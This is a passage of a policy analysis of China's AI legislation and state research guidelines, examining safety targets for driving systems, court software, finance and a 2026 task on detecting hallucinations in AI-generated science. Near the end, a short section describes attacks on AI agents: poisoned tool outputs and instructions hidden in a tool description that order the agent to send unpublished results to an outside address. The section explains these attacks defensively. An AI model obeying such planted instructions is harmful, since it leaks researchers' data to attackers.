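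China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Whether it met the 2017 plan's goal of an initial legal system by 2025 depends on how much weight one gives to the departmental rules. Chen Lei's *Give Prominence to Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development* (2026) describes two official plans published on 11 May 2026. In one, the State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. In the other, the legislature's standing committee told the bodies concerned to research and draft AI legislation, but promised to review it only if circumstances allowed.

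The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has since promised twice to speed up the process. *China to Speed Up the AI Law* (IT Home, 2026) reported the first promise on 31 July. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the commission, repeated the promise and added that there would be safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin.

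Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended the slow approach, telling Chen that China should first make rules for particular uses and write a unified law when conditions are ready. Zhi argued that because AI has so many uses, a law covering all of them could end up as a list of vague principles. Wang Yi (2026), in *Reconstructing the Purpose of AI Legislation*, argues that the present rules, scattered across many laws, leave some problems uncovered and regulate others twice. Wang wants a single AI law with trust as its central purpose, which is close to the title of task 5.6. Such a law would still need a way to tell whether a system deserves trust, a problem MOST left unsolved in task 3.3.

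Scholars also disagree about how to handle risk. *China's AI Legislation* (2026), an essay in the journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues against building a law around a list of risks, and says the number of risks a regulator can name matters less than whether a system's power, intelligence and job fit together. MOST did nearly the opposite in August 2022, when it added a requirement for at least three kinds of risk to the law task. A list is easier for officials to check, but a team can add to it without learning which systems are dangerous.

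Zhi's agenda for the next three to five years overlaps with task 5.6. It includes moving the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking laws, and dividing legal responsibility among developers, providers and users. The task had covered transparency, assessment and accountability four years earlier, so any proposals its team made have not yet settled these subjects in national law.

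## Safety requirements for vehicles, courts and robots

The 2022 law task listed self-driving cars and courts among the fields that needed better rules. MOST was also paying engineers to build AI for both, and some of these engineering tasks required the product to meet safety or trust conditions.

### Sharing control of a car

Task 2.3 of the AI megaproject's 2020 guideline covers cars that a driver and a computer steer together. MOST justified the task on the grounds that driverless vehicles adapt poorly to real traffic and are not very safe in it. The computer has to recognize what the driver is doing and intends to do, and both have to understand the traffic in the same way.

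Averaging the driver's and the computer's steering commands is a simple way to share control, but it can be dangerous. If a pedestrian is straight ahead, the driver may steer left while the computer steers right, and the average sends the car into the pedestrian. The car therefore needs a rule for whose command it follows in an emergency. It also needs a fail-safe, such as slowing to a stop, in case the computer fails or the driver does not respond. If a distracted driver needs five seconds to take over at 100 km/h, the car travels about 140 meters first.

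MOST named sensible things to measure but set almost no thresholds. The team had to propose and verify its own indicators for how accurately the system reads the driver's behavior and intentions, and for how quickly it recalculates the division of control and the fail-safe response in an emergency. Because MOST set no minimum rate for these recalculations, a system that did them only once a second could meet the requirement.

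The only numerical target for trust is that drivers should rate the system at least 8 out of 10 for predictability and satisfaction. Predictability matters because a driver who cannot anticipate the system may steer against it. But drivers rate the system mostly on ordinary trips, so a high score is weak evidence of how it behaves in emergencies.

The team also had to build a software simulator, a second simulator connected to real hardware, and a cloud learning platform. Simulators are useful for testing crashes, but they cover only the situations their developers included. MOST did not require a road test or set a maximum rate of crashes or failed handovers.

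### Attacks on driving systems

The Cyberspace Security Governance program's 2021 guideline included task 2.8, on the security of in-vehicle networks, which connect a car's brakes, engine, steering and entertainment system. On the most common type of network, messages carry no proof of which device sent them, so an attacker who controls one device can imitate another. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

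In task 4.2 of the 2023 guideline, MOST wanted driving systems to combine cybersecurity with functional safety, such as a second brake circuit in case the first fails. It had wanted the same combination for industrial control systems in 2018. Engineers need to plan safety and security together because they can conflict. For example, a car's doors should unlock after a crash so that rescuers can reach the passengers, but a thief who can fake the crash signal can then open the car.

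The task covers misperception only when an attacker causes it, for instance by altering a road sign. It leaves out errors that occur when every part works and nobody has attacked the system, such as camera software mistaking a white truck for bright sky. Such errors are a common weakness of AI, and carmakers have a separate standard for them, ISO 21448, because neither functional safety nor cybersecurity deals with them.

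The system had to recognize at least 20 types of attack, including attempts to overload it, deceive its sensors or take over its controls. Its accuracy had to average at least 98%, and its false alarm rate at most 5%. A detector could reach the 98% average by catching every attack of 19 types but only 60% of the twentieth, even if the twentieth type were takeovers of the steering.

MOST also wanted the system to recognize unknown attacks. A team could test this by withholding some types of attack from the engineers until the end, but the indicators do not require it. Another requirement was to hide the car's core algorithms and adjust them while they run. This makes attacks harder, but it also makes the car's safety harder to prove, because the software on the road may differ from the version engineers tested.

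### Why 98% can mean very little

As with malicious updates in distributed learning, false alarms can outnumber real ones, especially when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target 100 of a fleet's 100,000 trips. If "98% accuracy" means that the detector catches 98% of attacks, it would raise 98 real alarms and up to 4,995 false ones (5% of the normal trips), so as few as one in 52 alarms would be real. In a laboratory test with attacks on half of the trips, the same detector would raise 49,000 real alarms and up to 2,500 false ones, so at least 95% of its alarms would be real.

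"Accuracy" could also mean the share of all trips that the detector classifies correctly. In that case, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of the fleet's trips but miss every attack.

It is also unclear what the 5% refers to. If it means 5% of trips, a commuter making two trips a day would get a false alarm about every ten days and might learn to ignore the alarms. If the detector made a decision every second, a 5% rate would produce 180 false alarms an hour. A car that stopped at each one would be unusable and could cause accidents.

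MOST avoided this problem elsewhere in the same guideline. Task 3.1, on detecting hidden "dark web" traffic, specifies that such traffic makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and requires a "Bayesian" detection precision of at least 90%, which presumably means that at least 90% of alarms must be real. Under that rule, the driving detector in the example could raise at most 10 false alarms instead of 4,995.

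### Software that proposes rulings

The Social Governance and Smart Society program is part of the "Safe China" policy, and many of its tasks are to develop tools for police, courts, prosecutors, customs officers and financial regulators. MOST's *2022 Guideline for the "Social Governance and Smart Society" Key Special Program* offered 409 million yuan for 26 projects. *Anquan* in this program usually means public security. Only a few tasks require the AI itself to be explainable, fair or resistant to attack.

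The most ambitious of these was for software that proposes rulings in every type of civil, criminal and administrative case. The software would recommend charges, prison terms and the outcome of civil claims. MOST offered up to 16 million yuan in an open competition (*jiebang guashuai*), which had no limits on the leader's age, degree or job title. The winning team had to sign a pledge, pass a check after 12 months and finish within three years.

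The software had to predict the rulings in at least 100,000 past judgments, with at least 90% accuracy for cases with one or two parties and 80% for cases with more. The test counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the court's ruling, so repeating a judge's mistake counts as correct. If judges had treated migrants more harshly than local residents, a program that did the same would score well.

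The software also had to give reasons based on the facts and the law for at least 23 crimes, 15 kinds of civil dispute and five kinds of administrative case. MOST wanted to compare these reasons with those in at least 10,000 real cases and required 85% accuracy, judged by similarity. If the measure relies on wording, it can give a high score to reasons that contradict the real ones. "The defendant knew that the goods were stolen" and "The defendant did not know that the goods were stolen" are nearly identical, but one can support a conviction and the other an acquittal. A program can also reach its result in one way and write a convincing justification afterwards, so the judge may not be able to learn from even a good text why the program recommended a particular sentence.

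In Task 2.2 of the same guideline, the software supervises the judges instead. It looks for delayed cases, improper interference, and different rulings in similar cases. For this task, MOST specified a test with 100,000 normal cases and at least 10,000 problem cases. For most parts of the task, it also set separate targets for accuracy and for the share of problems found. The second target is essential because a program that called every case normal would be right about 91% of the time but find none of the problems.

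The *Draft for Comment on the 2024 Guideline* (2024) for the program includes a similar task for prosecutors. The system must predict sentences for at least 20 crimes with 90% accuracy and use at least three techniques to explain them. The draft does not specify how close a prediction must be, so it is unclear whether a prediction of 34 months counts as correct when the court imposed 36. It also does not require that a prosecutor or defendant be able to understand the explanations.

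The same system must warn of abnormal convictions with 98% accuracy. If fewer than 2% of convictions are abnormal, a system could reach that accuracy without ever giving a warning.

### Fairness, finance and online video

MOST's *Draft for Comment on the 2022 Guideline* for the program had stronger fairness requirements than the final version. Task 3.4 of the draft, on social credit, called for at least 12 models to check whether credit scoring is valid and fair, three sets of assessment tools, and a way to recognize and correct the misuse of social credit. These checks mattered because the same task also called for at least 15 models to score former prisoners, drug users and other "key" groups, with a required accuracy of only 75%.

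Task 5.1 of the draft required the team to analyze the algorithms of more than 3,000 educational apps, rate their transparency on at least three levels, and detect at least 80% of cases of discrimination, bias and addictive design. Task 3.1 would have simulated how recommendation algorithms, heavy reliance on AI in schools and biased credit scores affect society.

None of the three tasks is in the final guideline. MOST dropped 11 of the draft's 38 tasks and moved the one on rulings to the open competition. The cuts removed the program's most detailed tests for fairness, but that was probably not their aim, because MOST also dropped tasks on sea patrols and identifying suspects by smell.

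MOST kept Task 4.5, on identifying people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice in online finance, and made it stricter. It reserved the task for young scientists, with 5 million yuan in funding. The system had to resist at least 20 kinds of adversarial attack and identify people with at least 90% accuracy on 500,000 samples, including adversarial ones. MOST did not specify what share of the samples would be adversarial. If it were 10%, a system could reach 90% accuracy while failing on every adversarial sample, as long as it identified everyone else correctly.

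In the final version, MOST added that nobody should be able to reconstruct a person's face or fingerprint from the stored data, and that the data must be revocable. Revocability matters because people cannot change a stolen fingerprint as they would a password. MOST also named two of the attacks, L-BFGS and Houdini, but resisting them is a modest test because researchers had published both by 2017.

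MOST's *2023 Guideline for the "Social Governance and Smart Society" Key Special Program* required every project involving AI to follow national research ethics rules and the AI governance committee's ethical norms. Applicants planning medical research on people also had to submit a preliminary ethics opinion and pass a review before starting. The AI clause required neither, so a team could meet it by promising to follow the rules and norms.

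Task 4.1 of that guideline covers AI models in finance, such as those that rate borrowers or detect fraud. MOST named discrimination and privacy violations as problems, but none of the indicators measures discrimination. The team had to recognize at least 90% of model risks "in actual application", a share that nobody can calculate without knowing how many risks the team missed. The team also had to assess models with synthetic data that closely match real data. If a bank has unfairly refused loans to women, accurate synthetic data will reproduce that pattern, and a test that treats the data as correct will not expose it.

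Task 4.2, on monitoring cross-border payments, has clearer targets. A tool must explain how risk spreads through at least five links in a chain of transactions, and at least 75% of the payments it flags for money laundering must be real cases. A related model in the same task must reach 80%. MOST may have accepted lower precision in return for an explanation, which is reasonable if the explanation helps an innocent company challenge a blocked payment. The team must also evaluate at least 90% of the deployed models for performance, privacy, security and robustness.

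Task 3.1, on recommendation algorithms for online video, used a different definition of failure, based on the content an algorithm promoted. MOST blamed profit-seeking algorithms for spreading content with an "improper" orientation and drawing viewers away from mainstream values. The team had to imitate each platform's algorithm from the outside with at least 85% accuracy and find at least 70% of its flaws of this kind. An algorithm could therefore pass even if it discriminated between users, and could fail for recommending lawful criticism that officials considered improper.

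The 2024 draft repeats this task but drops the 70% target and requires identifying at least 1,000 improper recommendations a year. This quota is a poor measure of safety because, if platforms improve, the regulator will have to search harder or widen its definition of "improper" to meet it.

The draft also includes a task on AI in capital markets, which requires the team to recognize at least 100 classes of security flaws in large models and detect false or prohibited content. The same team must build at least 30 models for investment research, financial advice and other uses. Building these models teaches the team how they fail, but also gives it a reason to overlook their failures.

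### Who tests for failure

| Task | What counts as failure | Who tests or tries out the system |
|---|---|---|
| Shared driving, 2020 | A poor handover, or a car that drivers find unpredictable | Drivers give ratings; no outside safety tester |
| Attacks on driving systems, 2023 | A missed intrusion or a false alarm | Expert reviewers, an outside tester or a user department |
| Proposed rulings, 2022 | A ruling or reasons unlike the court's | Outside testers and at least two courts at provincial level or above |
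| Financial models, 2023 | An unrecognized risk in a model or its data | At least six financial institutions, including a regulator |
| Online video, 2023 | A recommendation with an "improper" orientation | The broadcasting regulator's monitoring body and at least two platforms |
| Sentencing aid, 2024 draft | An abnormal sentence or conviction that the system misses | At least three prosecutors' offices |

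Because the 2023 driving task used the word "or", the managing agency could rely on expert reviewers alone. The team also had to build its own test platform, with at least 20 ways to attack the car. An independent tester using different attacks would provide better evidence.

In the other programs, most outside bodies take part in a demonstration, which is a weaker check than a test. A court that tries the software for a few months may learn that it saves time, but is unlikely to find a rare error. None of these tasks gives a role to defendants, borrowers or other people whom a wrong decision would harm, although they have the strongest reason to look for errors.

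### Robots, vehicles and software in 2025

The AI megaproject's 2020 task on household robots has no safety target, although robots that work near people can injure them. MOST wanted the robots to learn at least 20 household tasks and work in at least 20 residential communities, care homes, rehabilitation centers or similar places. It did not limit how hard a robot may press against a person or require it to stop when someone falls in its path.

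In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) invited applications in seven of the key special programs it had taken over, including intelligent robots, new-energy vehicles, industrial software, and advanced computing and emerging software. Applicants had to log in to the national application system to read the guidelines, so the public notice does not show whether any task has a safety target.

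The notice itself sets only a general condition. If a project raises questions of ethics or safety, its leaders and members should study the subject and obey the relevant laws and ethical rules. The ministry gave biosafety and information security as examples of safety questions, but not accidents with robots or vehicles, and it did not require a test.

It also planned to use technology readiness levels for some tasks. The levels usually run from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for a product proven in real use, and they measure maturity rather than safety. A care robot that lifts patients successfully in 99 of 100 trials may look nearly ready for use, but a nursing home that does 50 lifts a day would have a failure about every two days at that rate.

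## New managers and less public guidelines, 2023 to 2025

Until 2023, MOST issued the guidelines for robots, vehicles and industrial software. In March 2023, the Communist Party and the State Council reorganized China's science bureaucracy, which allowed the industry ministry to issue these guidelines in December 2025. The reform also put a Party commission above MOST and moved the agency that had handled the AI megaproject. The megaproject later got a new name and its own office, and its guidelines are now much harder for outsiders to access.

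### A Party commission above the ministry

The Central Science and Technology Commission decides research strategy for the Party leadership. Its duties include choosing major research projects, planning the national laboratories, and combining military and civilian research, according to the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). MOST does the commission's office work.

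The reform abolished four leading groups, including the one on science and technology reform that the State Council had chosen in 2017 to coordinate the AI plan. It kept the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission as an expert committee under the new commission, but the ethics commission was no longer a decision-making body of the State Council.

Analysts disagree about whether the reorganization strengthened or weakened MOST. CSET's introduction to the translation describes the ministry as weakened. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) expected it to lose money and the direct management of projects but gain influence, because it would serve a commission that Xi Jinping would probably chair. Losing project management matters more for the research guidelines than gaining influence, because whoever runs a program writes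 its tasks.

The commission is hard to follow from outside. By mid-June 2023, three months after its creation, it had not announced its members or any activities. As a Party body, it is also largely exempt from China's rules on open government information, which apply to administrative bodies.

Its main task is to run what officials call the "new-style whole-of-nation system". The state picks a target, usually a product that China cannot reliably import, and puts a state company or research institute in charge of a consortium that takes the work from research to use. Naughton and colleagues pieced this description together from scattered sources because the details are generally considered classified. They quote Huang Shoufeng of Xiamen University, who says the system's highest aim is national security, which is yet another meaning of *anquan*. A consortium can serve national security by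 making a chip that the United States refuses to sell, without making any AI system safer.

### Programs return to the ministries

MOST kept responsibility for basic research, national laboratories and the National Science and Technology Major Projects. It gave up planning for agricultural research, social development and high technology, the last of which went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under the plan sent to the legislature, it also lost four managing agencies (People's Daily, 2023). The rural technology center moved to the agriculture ministry and the biotechnology center to the National Health Commission. The other two, including the High Technology Research and Development Center, moved to the National Natural Science Foundation.

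In 2021, applicants to the AI megaproject had to call the High Technology Center. The center's move to the Foundation did not fully separate it from MOST, because MOST still oversees the Foundation. In a 2018 reorganization, officials had promised to take the ministry out of direct project management, under the slogan of separating the athletes from the referees. They repeated the promise in 2023, which Naughton and colleagues read as a sign that the first attempt had failed.

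The reform partly reversed the 2014 one by starting to hand research programs back to the ministries. Management is less fragmented than before 2014 because the ministries share general rules and one application system, but they also add their own rules. Beijing Forestry University's 2026 handbook for its researchers includes the Ministry of Natural Resources' detailed rules after the general ones from MOST and the finance ministry. The Foundation issued its own trial rules in January 2025. Under its own rules, the industry ministry is responsible for the results of its programs and hires managing agencies to run the projects.

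Some managers are not ministries. In May 2025, a technology innovation center for the Beijing region sponsored a call for AI-driven science, which NYU Shanghai passed on to its staff (*2025 AI-Driven Scientific Research Projects under the National Key R&D Program*, 2025). MOST's international department still issues guidelines for research with foreign governments and with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as it did in November 2024 (MOST, 2024).

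As a result, an AI safety topic that concerns several bodies can now go unfunded by any of them. The industry ministry's notice of December 2025 covers seven programs, including those on robots, vehicles and software, where unsafe AI could do direct harm. It does not cover Cyberspace Security Governance, the program with the most detailed tasks on attacks against AI models. If a weakness affects robots, cars and court software, each manager can reasonably expect another to pay for the research.

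### How the industry ministry runs its competition

The industry ministry's notice closely resembles those MOST used to issue. Experts who helped write a guideline still cannot, in principle, apply under it. The ministry also kept the minimum of 50 days for applications, although the revised rules of 2024 no longer require it. Applicants upload their documents to the same national system, which MOST still runs.

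Under MOST's two-step procedure, only shortlisted teams had to write a full application. The industry ministry has a single round, so every team must write one at the start. This is quicker, but it discourages small groups with unusual ideas, because they must write the full application before any reviewer has shown interest. MOST's own notice of November 2024 also asked for a full application in one step.

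The guidelines themselves are behind the system's login, in a menu whose Chinese name means "public notices".

### A new name for the AI megaproject

In May 2022, MOST still used the old name, Science and Technology Innovation 2030, on its draft guideline for the AI megaproject. By November 2025, the project had become a National Science and Technology Major Project, and its own project office issued the new guideline, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). It is unclear exactly when the name changed.

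The change looks like a relabeling of the same project. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Notice on Applications for 2026 Projects in the New Materials Major Project* gives the title of a sister project on new materials with the new name, followed by the old one in brackets. The idea behind the new name was already present in 2015, when Xi Jinping presented the projects for 2030 as a second round of the 16 megaprojects then under way, according to Naughton and colleagues.

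It is harder to establish who is in charge, because the office's public calls do not name the body that houses it. MOST is one candidate, since the 2023 plan left the major projects with it, but it does not necessarily run every one. In the new materials project, which belongs to the same family, the provinces and central departments send their recommended applicants to the industry ministry, and MOST receives only a copy of the notice. The industry ministry is a second candidate because it took over high-technology policy. The High Technology Center, now part of the Foundation, may still do the daily work, but no public document from 2025 confirms this. The Shanghai commission took applications and answered questions, as a local science department normally does for institutions in its area.

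If a safety task fails to appear, or a project misses its targets, an outsider cannot tell which minister to hold accountable.

The new materials notice also shows the kind of terms a major project can now set. Most tasks require at least three or four yuan from other sources for every yuan of central funds, and the state pays its share some time after it approves the project. Under the three-to-one rule, a team promised 10 million yuan would have to raise at least 30 million elsewhere and also cover the state's 10 million until it arrives. Companies must lead many of the tasks, and a future user of the product must take part.

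These terms suit a turbine blade, which can pass or fail a test. They would suit AI safety research much less, because a proof that a verification method cannot work is a useful result but not a product. The ministry seems aware of this difference, since it pays in advance for a task on measuring stress and defects in alloys, the closest thing in its notice to safety testing. It is unknown whether the AI megaproject has adopted any of these terms.

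### From public posting to a login

| Guideline for the AI megaproject | Issued by | Access to the text | Central funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MOST | Posted openly | 870 million yuan |
| 2020 | MOST | Posted openly on the ministry's site | 560 million yuan |
| 2021 | MOST | Announced in a notice to provinces and departments | 534 million yuan |
| 2022 | MOST | Registered users only | 472 million yuan |
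| 2023 and 2024 | Unclear whether any appeared | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2025, first batch | Project office | Public notice without the tasks | Not in the public notice |

The gap in 2023 and 2024 has at least two possible explanations. The reorganization may have delayed the next guideline while new managers took over, or guidelines may have been published behind the login with no public trace. The second is plausible because other programs were publishing this way. For example, a line under the title of a 2023 Key R&D Program guideline on how organs develop and regulate their metabolism restricts it to logged-in users.

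That guideline covered the growth of organs, which few people would consider a state secret, so MOST probably required the login as a general rule and not as a special precaution for AI. The text behind the login was as detailed as before and still gave the budget, 365 million yuan for 16 projects and another 15 million for five young scientist projects.

MOST put the AI guideline behind a login in August 2022, two months before Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports, so the login was not a reaction to those controls either. The government was already withholding research plans before then. According to Naughton and colleagues, it had never released its science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035, which began in 2021.

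The login is a small obstacle for Chinese universities, whose research offices have accounts. Copies of the guidelines also leak, and several that ended up on university websites have an institution's name printed across the page. The 2022 draft for the AI megaproject, for example, has Peking University's name and a code number. The system apparently stamps each copy so that officials can trace who passed it on. People without a registered institution, such as journalists, foreign researchers and independent safety experts, have to depend on these leaks.

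### What "open" projects leave out

In June 2026, the AI project office invited applications for "open projects" (*gongkai xiangmu*), as NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) shows. The label implies that some projects are not open. The oil and gas major project had used the same label for two projects a year earlier, in the *Notice on the 2025 Guideline for Open Projects in the Oil and Gas Major Project* (2025).

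*Gongkai* ("open") can mean that a project is not secret, or that anyone qualified may compete for it. A project that is not *gongkai* could therefore be classified, or it could be an ordinary project that officials assigned directly to a chosen institute. Direct assignment would fit the whole-of-nation system well, since the state often knows in advance which company it wants in charge.

The new materials notice covers only projects "in open competition", and gaps in its numbering suggest how many tasks may be missing. Task 1.3 follows 1.1, 2.5 follows 2.1, and 4.6 follows 4.4, so at least five numbers are absent. Officials may have classified those tasks, assigned them without competition, postponed them or dropped them. Military relevance alone does not seem to have kept a task off the list, because one open task is for heat and sound insulation on ships that the ministry counts as key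 strategic equipment.

This does not prove that the AI megaproject became more secretive in substance. Classified projects in the Key R&D Program already had a separate channel under the 2017 rules, and the AI guidelines of 2018 and 2020 may have been incomplete too. But readers of those early guidelines could see every task that was open to competition and check whether safety was among them.

### Safety promises from the center, 2024 and 2025

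As the guidelines became less public, China's leaders began to say more about AI safety. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee promised a system for supervising the safety of AI at its Third Plenum, a meeting on economic and other reforms. The promise is a single clause in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Supervision is a task for regulators, but they would need researchers to supply tests.

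The Politburo, the Party's top leadership group of about two dozen people, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi Jinping said AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who was first author on the 2017 review about keeping people involved in machines' decisions.

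In August 2025, the State Council published its opinions on "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. It made security and controllability one of four basic principles and repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also named opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that sound convincing) and algorithmic discrimination as risks to prevent.

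Early warning and emergency response were already in the 2017 plan. The targets were again unbalanced. The State Council wanted more than 70% of people and organizations to be using new smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but it set no figure for safety. A ministry that has to report progress on both will find adoption much easier to measure than safety.

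*Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025), a commentary on the opinions published in MOST's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, comes closer to a research agenda. It recommends explainable AI, adversarial training, testing in many settings and ways to detect false content. The first three had been in MOST's guidelines for years. Its proposal for alignment (making a model's behavior fit intended values) is more specific to China. It calls for developers to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, to instill traditional culture and core socialist values.

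A model trained in this way could follow official values and still give a patient the wrong dose. The commentary treats such errors as a separate problem of accuracy. It also describes today's risks as specific to the current stage of development and predicts that progress in explainability, alignment and risk assessment will deal with them. It gives no evidence for this prediction, and the slow progress of formal verification since 2020 is a reason to doubt it.

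### The first batch of 2025

The guideline for the AI megaproject's first batch of 2025 was the first that could have fulfilled these promises. The Shanghai commission accepted applications from 7 to 30 November and posted its English notice on 14 November, a week after applications opened. The notice explains how to upload documents and who may lead a project, but it lists no tasks, so it does not show whether any concern safety.

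The AI Plus opinions may have come too late to influence the tasks. They were published only about ten weeks before applications opened, which left very little time to draft, review and approve a new task. The April Politburo session was about half a year before applications opened and the Third Plenum well over a year before, so a task on monitoring or early warning could have been added after either. But MOST had always based its guidelines on the megaproject's implementation plan. If the project office did the same, a speech would have changed the tasks only if the plan left room for it.

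The notice allowed foreign scientists, and scientists from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, to lead projects if an institution on the mainland employed them, even part-time. Officials therefore probably did not consider the tasks in this batch sensitive. Such scientists can read the guideline and apply, so the people who cannot read it are mostly those who would study or criticize it.

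## The 2026 task on scientific errors made by AI

The AI project office's *Guideline for the First Batch of Open Projects in 2026* lists six tasks in four groups for the AI megaproject's next batch, all on using AI for scientific research. The tasks are known from a copy of the guideline on South China Agricultural University's website. Task 4.1, the only one mainly about safety, funds tools that find and repair hallucinations in scientific work by AI, such as invented citations and experiments that nobody could carry out.

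The office published the guideline on 16 June 2026 and accepted applications from 23 June to 17 July, according to its public notice. Teams had 31 days from publication to deadline, compared with the 50 that MOST used to allow. NYU Shanghai asked its researchers to express interest by 22 June, six days after publication.

The largest task, 1.1, is for AI agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyze the results in nine fields, including chemistry, drug discovery and high-energy physics. The agents must succeed in at least 95% of their main tasks, make research at least three times as efficient and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs. The other four tasks cover scientific data, storage and software for supercomputers. The guideline allows up to 43 two-year projects, three of them under task 4.1, and gives no budget.

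At least two more calls followed in 2026. A list of funding deadlines from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) includes a batch, due on 4 September, in which a contest replaces the usual expert review. On 27 November, the project office announced the first batch for 2027, with applications open from 4 to 27 December. The November notice does not list the tasks, but unlike the June notice, it requires any project that raises ethical questions to go through an ethics review and submit the documents.

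### Checking a scientific argument

Suppose an AI system proposes an experiment to get more ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Its report contains factual claims, citations, data, an explanation of why the method should work, and a laboratory plan. Task 4.1 covers a different check for each of these parts.

The first check is for false statements. The system might write that the reaction absorbs heat when it releases heat. A tool can split the report into claims and compare the important ones with textbooks and databases. This works well for settled facts but less well at the edge of a field, where sources disagree or a newer result has replaced an older one. The project office therefore also wanted the tool to recognize outdated knowledge.

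A citation may refer to a paper that does not exist, give the wrong title or author for a real one, or correctly identify a paper that does not support the claim. Searching a library catalog exposes most invented papers, but finding the last kind of error requires reading the paper.

Next, the tool traces the data to their source. If the report uses a table of ammonia yields, the tool should find out which laboratory measured them and whether anyone has changed them since. For example, an AI system may have filled gaps in the table with estimates that a later user mistook for measurements. The office called this data contamination.

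The fourth check concerns cause and effect. The office wanted tools that detect arguments that appear consistent but violate a scientific law. For example, the report might contain the argument that a better catalyst speeds up the reaction, so more ammonia will be present at equilibrium. This is wrong because a catalyst also speeds up the reverse reaction and does not change the equilibrium. The tools must also detect arguments that reverse cause and effect. If patients who take a certain drug have high blood pressure, the drug may have caused it, or doctors may have prescribed the drug because of it.

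An experiment can also be sound in theory but impossible to carry out with the laboratory's equipment. For example, the plan might call for a pressure of 600 bar when the reactor is only safe up to 200 bar. To find this error, the tool needs information about the equipment as well as about chemistry.

Finally, the tool must show where each error is, provide the evidence and produce a correction that other people can check. Correcting an error can be hard because much of a report may depend on it. Once the tool removes the false claim about the catalyst, for example, there may be no reason left for the experiment. The office also wanted the model or agent itself repaired so that the next version does not make the same mistake, and it wanted a record that lets others repeat the tests.

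The office called the checks on scientific laws "mechanism alignment" (*jili duiqi*). The term means only that the system's output agrees with how the physical world works, not that it agrees with human values. A workable recipe for a nerve agent would pass all of the task's checks if its facts, citations and chemistry were correct. The task does not mention dangerous experiments, though a team might choose to cover them.

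### Poisoned tools and errors that spread

Task 4.1 also covers deliberate attacks. AI agents use outside tools such as databases, search engines and calculators, and an attacker who controls one of these can mislead the agent. In a simple attack, the attacker makes a database return a false melting point. The agent then reasons correctly from that number, so checking only its reasoning would not reveal the error, but comparing the number with an independent database might.

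An attacker can also hide instructions in the text that describes a tool to the agent, such as an order to send unpublished results to an outside address. The agent's scientific report could still be entirely accurate. Stopping this attack requires limiting what the agent is allowed to do, which is a different problem from detecting hallucinations.

Errors can also grow when several agents work together. One agent might guess a value, a second repeat it as fact, and a third treat the two reports as independent confirmation. If each of five agents in a chain introduces an error 5% of the time, and none notices the others' errors, about 23% of the final results will contain at least one error. This risk is relevant to task 1.1 of the guideline, whose agents must be able to work under a common system that automatically assigns and combines their work.

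The office's remedy is an evidence chain that links each important claim to its original source, so a reader could see that both reports depend on the same guess. But none of the indicators specifically measures poisoned tools or the spread of errors between agents. The guideline requires a team to handle at least ten new types of security risk but does not specify which ones.

### What the targets require

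| Subject | Minimum target |
|---|---|
| Test set for hallucinations | 10 specialized fields |
| Tracing the source of data | 85% accuracy |
| Recognizing outdated knowledge | 80% accuracy |
| False citations | 90% detection rate and 90% accuracy |
| Known hallucinations, violations of scientific laws, impossible plans and 10 new types of risk | 90% accuracy in detection and repair |
| Average hallucination rate in the main uses | A fall of 15%, with no loss of general ability |
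| Share of proposals that can be carried out | A rise of 15% |
| Use in practice | Three research fields |

The office did not specify whether the 15% changes are relative or absolute, and MOST left the same ambiguity in its 2022 target for trustworthy models. If 20% of a system's statements are hallucinations, a relative fall of 15% would bring the rate down to 17%, while an absolute fall of 15 percentage points would bring it down to 5%. A system that starts at 10% could only meet the relative version, because the absolute one would require a rate below zero.

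Like the 2022 target, the target for workable proposals can be impossible to meet for a system that is already good. If 90% of a system's proposals are workable, a 15% rise would take the share above 100%.

The hallucination target also fits badly with the 90% target for detection and repair. A tool that repaired 90% of all hallucinations would cut the rate from 20% to 2%, far lower than either 17% or 5%. The most likely explanation is that the 90% applies to kinds of error the team has included in its tests, while the average rate covers whatever goes wrong in actual use. If so, the drafters expected the tools to do much worse outside the laboratory, which is realistic.

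A team could lower the hallucination rate by making the model more cautious, but a model that answers only easy questions is of little use to a scientist. The task guards against this by requiring that the model preserve its general ability and that the system keep completing tasks such as writing papers and solving scientific problems. But the office did not choose the tests of general ability, so a team could pick ones that extra caution hardly affects.

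Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are false, and the tool correctly classifies 90% of the false ones and 90% of the genuine ones. It flags 45 false citations and 95 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 45 of the 140 flags, about one in three, are correct, and the tool misses five false citations.

Such a tool would still save a careful author a lot of work, because the author would check 140 citations by hand instead of 1,000. False alarms do more damage if the tool makes repairs automatically, since it could delete or replace 95 genuine citations while removing 45 false ones.

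"Accuracy" could instead mean that at least 90% of the citations the tool flags must be false. A tool that correctly flagged 45 false citations could then wrongly flag at most five genuine ones. The guideline does not define "accuracy", so two teams could both report 90% for tools of very different quality.

### How often AI gets citations wrong

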